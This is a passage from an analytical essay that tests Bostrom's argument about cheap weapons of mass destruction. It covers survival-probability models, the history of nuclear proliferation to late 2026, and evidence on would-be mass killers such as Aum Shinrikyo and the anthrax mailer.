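The survival formula assumes that actors are independent, but many of them would be members of the same laboratory, company or army. If 1,000 people each independently have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent. If they instead belong to ten organisations of 100 people, and each organisation acts as a whole with the same one in 1,000 chance, the total risk is 1 per cent. E should therefore be the number of independent decisions, which may be much smaller than the number of trained people.

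Links between actors can also raise the risk. Bostrom expects one successful attack to attract imitators, and a war or an extremist movement could make many people more dangerous at once. But failed attacks can lower the risk by frightening governments into acting. Sotos's model includes no failed attacks or near misses, so there are no warnings before civilisation ends.

P is the chance that an actor causes the harm, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the actor tries. The two are equal only if every attempt succeeds. Suppose that one capable actor in a million made an attempt each year, that one attempt in 20 worked technically, and that defences contained nine out of ten of those. P would then be one in 200 million, and the median survival time would be 200 times longer than if every attempt succeeded.

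Participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risks thought an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to cause extinction, which the tournament defined as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Clancy calculated from their estimates that an engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would cause extinction 0.2 per cent of the time according to superforecasters (people with an excellent record on forecasting questions) and 3.9 per cent of the time according to specialists in the field.

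If engineered pandemics occurred at the rate in the table's middle row, the median time to the first would still be 690 years. The median time to extinction would be about 18,000 years on the specialists' figures and about 350,000 on the superforecasters'. These figures are judgements about something that has never happened, and the two groups differ by a factor of 20. Clancy also had to assume a constant yearly risk once dangerous capabilities arrive. Even so, both groups thought an engineered pandemic would nearly always leave survivors, whereas a model with one final catastrophe assumes the opposite.

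Defence would change with E, too. If a million people can engineer microbes, many people can probably also develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, and Clancy offers a simple model of why large groups have more defensive options than small ones. E and P are therefore unlikely to change independently, although the formula allows them to. Defenders could still lose, since a vaccine has to reach billions of people and a pathogen may need only one release.

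### A risk that changes over time

Any constant yearly risk of catastrophe, however small, makes catastrophe mathematically certain eventually. This is true of any source of risk, not only cheap weapons. Whether a civilisation can survive indefinitely depends on how its risk changes over time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set this out with the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, which is E × P in Sotos's terms. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, and:

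chance of never having a catastrophe = e^(−cumulative risk)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The chance of lasting survival is zero if the cumulative risk grows without limit, and above zero if it adds up to a finite number. If the yearly risk starts at one in 1,000, as before, but halves every 50 years, the cumulative risk is 0.07 and the chance of never having a catastrophe is 93 per cent. If the risk stayed at one in 1,000, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be less than one in 20,000.

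Humanity can therefore have a long future only if the risk falls quickly enough, and people have to make it fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that rising wealth might lead them to do so. In their model, risk increases with the level of technology and decreases when society gives up some of its possible consumption for safety. Suppose that risk is proportional to technology and to the square of the share of possible consumption that people keep. If technology improves 16-fold and people go from consuming all they could to consuming an eighth of it, they still consume twice as much as before, and the risk falls to a quarter. A poor society would find such a sacrifice painful, but a rich one might well choose it, so risk could rise at first and fall later.

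This is a good reason to doubt that P must stay constant, but a weak reason to expect it to fall, because the calculation assumes a planner who can ban dangerous processes and enforce the ban. Cheap weapons are most dangerous where no such planner exists, as in Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that other writers have mostly asserted, without much defence, that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils".

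They also argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage. In their model, freezing technology at a level that carries any risk would make catastrophe inevitable. But speeding up lowers the risk only if protective technologies speed up along with the dangerous ones. In one of their examples, which supports differential technological development, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Long-term survival is then possible if dangerous technologies advance slowly, but its probability is zero if they advance quickly.

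### When nobody knows P

Sotos remarks that variation in P lowers a civilisation's chance of survival, which is correct if P varies between people. If 1,000 actors each have a P of one in 1,000, the chance of surviving the year is 36.8 per cent. If 990 are harmless and the other ten each have a P of 10 per cent, the average P is the same but the chance of survival falls to 34.9 per cent. For the tiny values of P that matter most, the difference is negligible.

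Another kind of spread has the opposite effect. All the actors may have much the same P, but nobody knows what it is. Suppose that a million people could end civilisation, and that P is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in 100,000. The chance that civilisation lasts 100 years is 90 per cent in the first case and practically zero in the second, so the overall chance is the average of the two, or about 45 per cent.

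Averaging the two values of P before using the formula gives a chance of survival with more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. Using their midpoint by orders of magnitude, one in ten million, gives a chance of less than one in 20,000, which is less extreme but still very wrong. No single value of P works well in the formula, because the chance of survival does not change evenly with P. Raising a P that is already fatal hardly changes the chance of survival, but lowering it enough increases that chance greatly.

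*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* restates a result by Sozou that shows the same effect with a continuous range of hazard rates. The result comes from research on why animals and people value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, since a store of food, for example, may be raided in the meantime. If the hazard rate is known, the chance that the store lasts to time t falls exponentially. If the rate is uncertain and follows a particular distribution with mean k, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + kt), which falls far more slowly.

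| Years | Survival if the yearly hazard is known to be 1% | Survival if it is uncertain, with an average of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1% |

The longer the period, the more the answer depends on the lowest rates that might be true.

In the example of a million people, the real chance of survival is either 90 per cent or almost nothing, and 45 per cent is the estimate of someone who doesn't know which. Uncertainty about P therefore doesn't make the world safer, but it does affect which policies look worthwhile. Halving E would raise the overall chance only from 45 to about 48 per cent, because civilisation would still almost certainly end if P were high. Cutting E to 100 people would raise it to 95 per cent. When the estimate of P may be off by a factor of 10,000, moderate restrictions help mostly if the world was already fairly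 safe.

People could learn which value of P was right by living in such a world. If a million people had the means and P were one in 100,000, there would be about ten catastrophes a year on average, so even one quiet year would be strong evidence for the lower figure. Past survival does not provide this evidence, because a million people have never had the means at once.

### What a silent sky shows

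The Fermi paradox might seem to independently support a high E × P, because something has to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Sotos calculates that only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would last 80 times the median survival time, since halving a number 80 times divides it by about 10²⁴. He considers this severe enough to be the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops life from spreading between the stars.

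But this assumes that every civilisation faces the same yearly risk. If the risk varied between civilisations as Sozou's formula describes, one in 81 would still exist after 80 median survival times. The survivors would be those that were careful or whose biology made engineered diseases difficult. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, make the general objection that self-destruction has to be extremely reliable to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. If 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the rest could still be visible across the sky.

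They find that the paradox mostly disappears when researchers replace single best guesses about the origin of life and intelligence with the full range of scientific uncertainty. Humanity is then quite likely to be alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe, even if no civilisation has ever destroyed itself. They conclude that the lack of any sign of other civilisations is no reason for pessimism about human survival. If they are right, astronomy does not support the estimate of decades to centuries for Earth. That estimate then depends entirely on the values of E and P, and the best evidence for those is the record of people who have tried to use such weapons.

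## Nuclear weapons since 1945: why they stayed out of most hands

Nuclear weapons are the closest real counterpart to the cheap weapons in the argument. One bomb can destroy a city, the basic science has been public since 1945, and states have built tens of thousands of bombs. Yet very few actors have ever owned one. This history tests the argument's second step, that very many people will be able to get the weapon.

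### Forecasts and outcome

In March 1963, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons. Asked at a news conference on 21 March whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) includes a gloomier forecast from before he took office, that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of the presidential term in 1964.

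| Year | Kennedy's forecast | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 at most, counting India |
| 2026 | none | 9 |

China got nuclear weapons in 1964, Israel probably got them in the late 1960s, and India tested a device in 1974. Pakistan and North Korea got them later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil after 1991. No private group is known to have had a nuclear weapon.

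Kennedy's forecast warned of what would happen "unless we are successful" in getting a test ban, so the outcome does not simply prove him wrong. But he got only a partial ban in August 1963, and a country that wanted a bomb could still test underground. Either other measures held back the spread or Kennedy had overestimated how many countries would want the weapon. He reasoned that no people willingly accepts defeat, which would give nearly every country a motive.

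### The first bomb and the next one

A nuclear weapon is cheap for a state that already makes them. According to a Brookings Institution study cited by Nielsen, one B83, an American bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars. That figure includes research, development and testing, but not the cost of keeping the bomb in service. Nielsen converts it to about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, or nearly $10 million per bomb. Buying the same energy as electricity would cost about $60 million.

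The Manhattan Project's $20 billion was some 2,000 times the price of one B83, and the Hiroshima bomb had about an eightieth of its power. The difference follows from a simple sum:

average cost per bomb = cost of the programme ÷ number of bombs + cost of one more bomb

If a weapons programme costs $20 billion and each extra bomb costs $10 million, a state that builds only one bomb pays about $20 billion for it. The average cost falls to $210 million per bomb if it builds 100, and to $12 million if it builds 10,000. The $20 billion figure comes from a wartime crash programme, and the $10 million figure from a weapon designed decades later by a country that had already paid for its laboratories and its supply of bomb material. Together they illustrate how the average cost falls as a state builds more bombs, but they are not an estimate for any particular country.

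The weapons therefore remain concentrated in the same few countries. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Nine states owned all of them, and Russia and the United States had about 83 per cent of the usable ones.

A low cost per weapon would matter far more if owners sold finished weapons, but no government is known to have sold or given a warhead to a private group. Governments have reason to refuse, because a buyer might use the weapon against them, or use it elsewhere and leave them to face the retaliation.

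### Scarce material and policy

Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American weapon designer, who thought fissile material was by far the greatest obstacle to making a bomb. Nielsen thinks it is fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make this material and that governments control its distribution. Bostrom likewise gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts only part of the credit for the small number of nuclear states.

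The scarcity of fissile material probably explains most of why private groups have not acquired nuclear weapons. A group without territory can't run a large plant to make the material unnoticed for years, whatever treaties its host government has signed, so it would have to get the material from a state. Policy still matters, because states have to guard what they hold.

Scarcity does not explain why so few governments have the bomb. North Korea is poor and isolated, yet SIPRI estimates that it has possibly assembled around 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. South Korea is rich and has none, although it had the ability and popular backing to build them. Its then president, Yoon Suk-yeol, warned in 2023 that the country could develop its own weapons rapidly (Monks 2026, *The five countries that could go nuclear next*). Taehwa Hong, a fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute,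 told Monks that public support for an arsenal had run at 70 to 80 per cent for over a decade.

Hong gives political reasons why South Korea has not built a bomb. It would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its trade-dependent economy would face sanctions, and it would strain its alliance with the United States, whose weaknesses the arsenal was meant to make up for. Japan might follow its example. Until recently, South Koreans also had good reason to trust the American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons, so they had less need for their own. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon an earlier weapons programme, and it did the same with Taiwan.

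The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea would have to leave to build nuclear weapons, dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the five that had tested one before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare what the countries without weapons have declared with what they find, to check that nobody has diverted material from power stations or research into weapons. A separate group of supplier countries, formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, restricts exports of nuclear equipment.

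No country has acquired nuclear weapons while remaining a member of the treaty. That record is impressive, but it partly reflects who joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed because they wanted to keep the option of building weapons. North Korea signed, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes as members. The treaty seems to work best on undecided countries, which the prospect of inspections, sanctions and nervous neighbours can dissuade.

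Scarcity and policy also depend on each other. Inspectors can check a promise not to make bombs because the material comes from a few large plants and can be measured. If people could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, as in Bostrom's story, nobody could verify compliance with a treaty. But scarcity alone would have left dozens of industrial countries free to build the plants.

### The Khan network

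Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, made the most serious attempt to sell a way round the bottleneck of producing bomb material. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took designs home and ran the enrichment programme that gave Pakistan its bomb material. From the late 1980s, he and a group of businessmen and engineers in several countries sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

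Libya agreed to buy a complete enrichment plant from the network, which also supplied documents on weapon design. American officials put the network's income from the deal at around $100 million, a two-hundredth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. But Libya lacked the tacit knowledge to use what it had bought. After several years it had no working plant, much of the equipment was still in crates, and by its own account it had nobody competent to evaluate the design.

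American and British intelligence agencies had followed Khan's network for years and had informants inside it. In October 2003 officials stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and found thousands of enrichment parts from a Malaysian factory. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and in December it gave up its programme and let inspectors in. Their findings, together with what the agencies already knew, made it hard for Pakistan to deny the network's activities. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest, and Pakistan never allowed foreign investigators to question him. Courts in several countries tried some of his associates. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council required every state to outlaw the supply of nuclear weapons to private groups.

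The trading network widened access, and the authorities took more than 15 years to stop it. Iran built its enrichment programme on the technology it bought. North Korea already had its own plutonium, and the network gave it a second route to a bomb. But all three known customers were governments. Even a buyer with a ready-made design needed land, money, engineers and many years, so the network could make a few more states capable of building weapons, but not thousands of individuals. Those requirements also made the trade possible to find, because it involved shiploads of unusual equipment.

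### The position in late 2026

The nine nuclear states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The total number of warheads has been falling since the Cold War, as Russia and the United States dismantled old ones, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. The number of usable warheads is already rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates it at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state, though even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said that France would no longer announce its size.

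New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that has since passed. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while they worked out a replacement. His administration wants an agreement that includes China, but no negotiations are under way.

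Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association points out that five nuclear powers made the same declaration in 2022, with a stronger commitment to disarmament, and have held a formal dialogue since 2010 with no tangible result.

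The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so. A newer treaty bans nuclear weapons altogether, but none of the nine nuclear states belongs to it. Its first review conference was scheduled for 30 November to 4 December (Asagiri 2026, *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*).

Iran is the hardest test of the inspection system. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the first strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but that Iran has not told inspectors what became of the uranium it had already enriched. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives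 the last known stock as 440.9 kilograms. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but it has made none since the bombing. Iran says that its programme is peaceful and that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks.

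The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2026 and voted 23 to 3 in September to report it to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to a series of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely, since both can veto it. Control over a scarce ingredient depends on limiting new production and on knowing where existing stocks are. The bombing set back Iran's ability to make new material, but it also left the outside world without knowledge of where the existing material was.

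Several other countries are discussing weapons more openly than before:

- In South Korea, 65 per cent of people wanted a national arsenal and 30 per cent opposed one in an August poll by Gallup Korea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026). The poll followed Trump's sudden order to cut joint military exercises.
- Japan might react to a South Korean bomb, or the other way round. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports on an American survey which suggests that support in either country could rise rapidly if the other went first.
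- In Poland, President Karol Nawrocki said in February that the country should pursue a nuclear project, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk, usually his opponent, expressed similar views.
- In August the Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear agreement that would open the way for Saudi Arabia to enrich its own reactor fuel. That is not a weapons programme, but the *New York Times* columnist W. J. Hennigan warned that the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Turkey would ask for the same terms.

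John Erath, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, told Monks that he did not expect any country to build nuclear weapons soon, but that several would follow if Iran did. If Iran, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, South Korea, Japan and Poland all built them, 15 countries would have nuclear weapons, the low end of Kennedy's range for the 1970s. That would be a grave failure of policy, but it would still be far from a world in which millions of people had the bomb.

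### Control needs something to control

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the risk may still have been serious. Counting each nuclear state from its first test, or from the late 1960s for Israel, gives about 500 state-years without an attack. If each state had a 0.6 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon each year, a run that long would happen about one time in 20. The record therefore lets us rule out much higher rates with some confidence, but not 0.6 per cent, which would mean a risk of about 5 per cent a year across nine nuclear states. The risk could also be negligible, and whether a nuclear war could cause extinction is a separate question.

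The record is much better evidence about access. Nuclear weapons have a low unit price, their scientific basis is well known and thousands of them exist, yet only nine countries have them 81 years after their invention. The argument about cheap weapons therefore fails for nuclear weapons at its second step.

Nuclear weapons stayed out of most hands because governments could control a bottleneck, the production of fissile material. A weapon that needed only common materials and widely available equipment would give inspectors nothing comparable to track, and a future equivalent of A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology to other countries, might sell to individuals. Governments also had time to negotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, and until then the difficulty of producing the material was the main limit on the weapons' spread. If a new weapon became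 easy to make within a few years of its discovery, people could be using it before governments agreed on what to inspect.

The nuclear bottleneck may not last, because it depends on how hard the material is to produce with present technology, and research could make production easier. Bostrom therefore urges scientists not to work on one enrichment method that might have this effect. He also doubts that any technology will ever provide an affordable defense against nuclear explosions. If he is right, a world that lost the bottleneck would stay vulnerable permanently.

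## Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters: how many people would use such weapons

The history of nuclear weapons is good evidence about access, but it is poor evidence about private people's motives because only governments have ever owned them. The argument's third step is that if very many private people could get a weapon able to end civilisation, a few would want to use it. Two cases are directly relevant. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted an apocalypse and had the money and followers to try to cause one. Its two sarin attacks killed about 22 people. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people, and the FBI blamed a single government scientist.

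### A cult that wanted an apocalypse

Aum mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas and was obsessed with the end of the world. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum itself had to set off the coming apocalypse, and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After the cult failed to win seats in Japan's parliament, it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes.

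Few private groups have had Aum's resources. It opened in Russia soon after the Soviet Union collapsed and attracted 30,000 to 50,000 members there, who made up most of its following, according to the Cult Education Institute's *25 Years After Tokyo Subway Attack*. It acquired Russian military technology, including a helicopter, and estimates of its wealth reached about a billion dollars.

On 27 June 1994, Aum Shinrikyo members released the nerve agent sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring 140. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, counting as injured those who received official compensation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 dead and adds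 that the cult had already attempted other chemical and biological attacks. Rai (2025), in *Japanese authorities fear sarin death cult founder's son is continuing his legacy*, gives at least 14 dead.

Asahara had hoped for far more destruction. According to *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), the cult expected an unprecedented third world war that only people with great karma or Aum's protection would survive. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, would have meant about 860 million deaths in 1995, some 40 million times the number who died in the two attacks. Japan broke up the cult and in 2018 executed Asahara and 12 of his disciples.

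Aum shows that a large, rich organisation can form around a leader who wants the world destroyed. It is weaker evidence of how many people share that wish. Most members took no part in the attacks, and even if several hundred had knowingly helped, they would have been only about 1 per cent of the following. Aum's successor groups had about 1,600 believers in January 2025, and more than 860 people joined in the decade to 2023, over half of them in their twenties or younger, according to *Aum Shinrikyo Successors Continue to Gain New Young Members*. Japan still monitors these groups, but joining one is weak evidence that a person would kill for Asahara's teachings.

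### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters arrived in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the Justice Department (2010), and led to the largest investigation of a biological attack in American history. Between 25 and 30 full-time investigators interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents, carried out 80 searches and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher, had acted alone.

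No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. He had denied any involvement, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *FBI closes book on 2001 anthrax killings*, and the investigation had already followed false leads for years. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a committee of independent scientists reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that the science by itself could not settle where the anthrax came from. The committee's vice-chair, David Relman, said that the evidence supported a link to a flask in Ivins's care but did not prove one, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). The FBI also relied on other kinds of evidence, so the review doesn't clear Ivins, but it leaves the attacker's identity less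 certain than the official announcement implied.

Investigators proposed a narrow motive. Their summary cited remarks by Ivins showing that "his life's work was in jeopardy" just before the letters, as quoted in HeraldNet's *FBI formally closes protracted anthrax case*. Afterwards the government gave his work new importance and honoured him for it, according to Newsday's *AP source*. If the FBI was right, the attacker wanted to frighten the country into valuing his field, so he needed it to survive.

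Aum Shinrikyo killed tens of millions of times fewer people than it aimed to, and the anthrax mailer, on the official account, had expert knowledge but no wish for mass death. Two cases can't show that skill and apocalyptic motives never occur together, and AI may weaken any tendency for them to stay separate. But the argument about cheap weapons requires both in the same person or group.

### Wanting many deaths and wanting everyone dead

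Torres divides the agents who might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe into five types: superintelligent machines, individuals with private grievances, radical environmentalists, religious terrorists who expect an apocalypse, and states. Torres leaves out most political terrorists because they want to change the world and need it to exist afterwards. For the same reason, Torres thinks states are unlikely to seek extinction, though a state could cause another kind of existential catastrophe by imposing a permanent worldwide tyranny.

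Someone who wants human extinction must accept their own death and want everyone else's. Torres found no notable group that did both. Thirty-nine members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997, believing that a spacecraft would collect them, but they attacked nobody. Aum attacked other people but expected its own members to survive.

Some individuals come closer to wanting human extinction. Torres thinks that the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a "doomsday button", since they were ready to die and wanted as many victims as possible. This is a guess about their state of mind, and their hatred of a school may not have extended to all of humanity. Philosophical beliefs could also lead someone to want extinction. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, and the philosopher R. N.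 Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to recommend painlessly destroying humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted this idea as its platform.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates what such people want from why they want it. The possible goals are to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to start an apocalyptic war and to cause extinction, and many dangerous people have only one of these as their final aim. James Ellison, who led the American militia The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, wanted to start an apocalyptic war. According to *Who shapes global risk*, a summary of Torres's earlier work, he thought a race war would hasten the return of Christ.

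| Attacker or group | Aim | Intended survivors | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Apocalyptic world war | The cult's members | About 22 in the two sarin attacks |
| Sender of the anthrax letters, on the FBI's account | New importance for his work | Nearly everyone | 5 |
| Theodore Kaczynski | End of industrial civilisation | Humanity, without its technology | 3 |
| RISE, a radical environmental group | Death of nearly everyone | A small band who would repopulate the Earth | None |
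| James Lee, who took hostages in 2010 | An end to human births | People already alive | None |

Only Lee's aim would have led to extinction, and he wanted people to bring it about by having no more children. RISE wanted to kill almost everybody, which would have far exceeded Bostrom's threshold, but its plan depended on some people surviving.

Attackers can do more harm than they intend. Somebody who wanted to kill a million people with a weapon that spread by itself might kill far more, and Torres notes that a doomsday cult could release something by accident while preparing for its chosen day. The people who could cause extinction with such a weapon therefore include everyone reckless enough to use it, a much larger group than those who want extinction. Aims matter more with weapons that destroy one place at a time, because an attacker has to keep choosing to attack.

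### How large is the willing minority?

Kallenborn and Ackerman accept Bostrom's reasoning about individuals and expect that, among eight billion people, a few will see human extinction as the solution to whatever troubles them. But they say a lone person would find it much harder than a group to cause harm on that scale, and nearly all of a group's members must share the motive. Thrill-seeking or loyalty to a relative may draw people into ordinary terrorism but would hardly make them accept the end of the world. A group therefore needs an ideology that calls for destruction, and few ideologies do. Besides negative utilitarianism, the plausible candidates are beliefs that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one and forms of environmentalism that treat humanity as a disease.

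They judge the chance of terrorists causing existential harm to be extremely low in the near to medium term. That judgement rests partly on how hard such harm is to cause, so it would not apply if one person could do it alone. The number of people willing to do it would then matter most.

Bostrom estimates that more than one person in a million would use cheap weapons of mass destruction. American mass shootings allow a rough check, because guns are easy to get in the United States and the attackers often expect to die. Lankford and Silver (2020), in *Why have public mass shootings become more deadly?*, used a list of 165 public shootings between 1966 and August 2019, each with at least four victims killed. That is about three a year in an average population of some 260 million, or one a year for every 85 million people. At that rate, roughly one person in a million would commit such a shooting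 over an 85-year life.

The match with Bostrom's figure is partly luck. The rate may be too high, because the United States has more of these attacks than most countries and shooting people in one building is a much smaller act than destroying a city. It may also be too low, because the list leaves out attackers who killed fewer than four people. Suppose that only one in a hundred of these killers would end civilisation if they could do it alone. If all 8.2 billion people had the means, there would be about one such person a year, and by the survival formula civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about nine months. If only 10,000 people had the means, it would have an even chance of lasting almost 600,000 years.

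The rarity of the motive is therefore a strong protection while few people have the means, but almost no protection if everybody does. The calculation for 10,000 people leaves out accidents and assumes that people with the means are as peaceful as everyone else. The anthrax letters are a reason to doubt that assumption. If Ivins sent them, the rate of killers among the few scientists with access to anthrax was far higher than the rate of mass shooters among the general public, although one case is not enough to estimate a reliable rate.

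### Have small attackers become deadlier?

If technology were steadily putting mass destruction within reach of individuals, the worst attacks by individuals should have been getting deadlier. But in The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, the writer Kevin Kelly proposes that a person working alone today can kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Weapons experts he asked estimated that one person could kill hundreds, about as many as someone could once have killed by sinking a ship or starting a fire. He admits he did not go through the historical record of mass murders, and he invites readers to send counterexamples.

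Kelly suspects that the same limit applies to teams. The 19 hijackers of September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or some 150 each. By his figures, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people and the atomic bombs killed 100,000 to 400,000, or between one and three per worker. Aum killed about 22 people, fewer than two for each of the 13 members whom Japan executed. He argues that killing more people at once takes more cooperation, and that a project that needs more people meets more resistance from those it tries to recruit.

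Counting the people who built the bomb is misleading, though, because their work, like the programme's cost, is spread over every bomb it makes. The bomber that attacked Hiroshima had a crew of 12. Once a weapon exists, anyone who holds a copy has its destructive power, and the argument about cheap weapons concerns a world where copies are everywhere. Aum also counts against Kelly's second reason, because resistance from inside did not stop it in time. It went on recruiting and working on weapons for nine months after it had killed eight people in Matsumoto.

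Hanson, the economist who named the Great Filter, responded to Bostrom's paper in 2018 by asking for data. Many people in the technology world were saying that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aeroplanes and hacking were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he had yet to see data showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but the Kalashnikov rifle and the nuclear weapon had about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

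Mass shootings in the United States have become deadlier. The criminologists Lankford and Silver report that the five deadliest had all happened since 2007, and that the record rose from 32 deaths at Virginia Tech to 49 in Orlando and then 58 in Las Vegas. Deaths from such attacks had risen even after adjusting for population growth, despite better emergency medicine and police training. Lankford and Silver attribute this mainly to changes in the attackers. More of them wanted fame and had studied earlier killers, and they planned for longer and chose more powerful weapons.

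In *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, Turner, Chermak and Freilich compared lone attackers with others across 230 killings by American extremists. For every death that a lone attacker caused, members of terrorist groups caused just over 0.6, and for every death or injury that a lone attacker caused, they caused about 0.3. Most of the differences in deaths alone were marginal. Turner and colleagues compared kinds of attacker at one time, so their result is not evidence of a trend, but it counts against the assumption that someone acting alone must be less dangerous than an organisation.

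These findings are compatible with Kelly's. A rise in the record from 32 deaths to 58 is serious for a police force, but it stays within his range of hundreds, and 58 is about one twenty-millionth of the 1.23 billion deaths that would now reach Bostrom's threshold. The rise also came from people using an old technology with more determination. It is relevant to cheap weapons because of the attackers' motives. Lankford and Silver's fame-seekers and imitators fit Bostrom's expectation that one spectacular attack would inspire more.

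The lack of a trend is weaker evidence against Bostrom's warning than Hanson and Kelly suggest. Bostrom is concerned about a sudden discovery, and there would be no trend beforehand whether or not one was coming. But the lack of a trend does undermine the claim that the world he warns about is already arriving gradually.

The political scientist John Mueller thinks people should expect claims of this sort to be wrong. *Simplicity and Spook* (Mueller 2005) argues that since 1945 the United States has habitually exaggerated foreign threats and then overreacted to them. In 1950 its military chiefs thought the invasion of South Korea was a feint before a general Soviet attack on Europe. In 1960 the CIA calculated that the Soviet economy might be three times the size of the American one by 2000. Mueller considers the fear of terrorism another such exaggeration, arguing that the country could absorb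 even extreme attacks and that alarm can do economic damage the terrorists could never do themselves.

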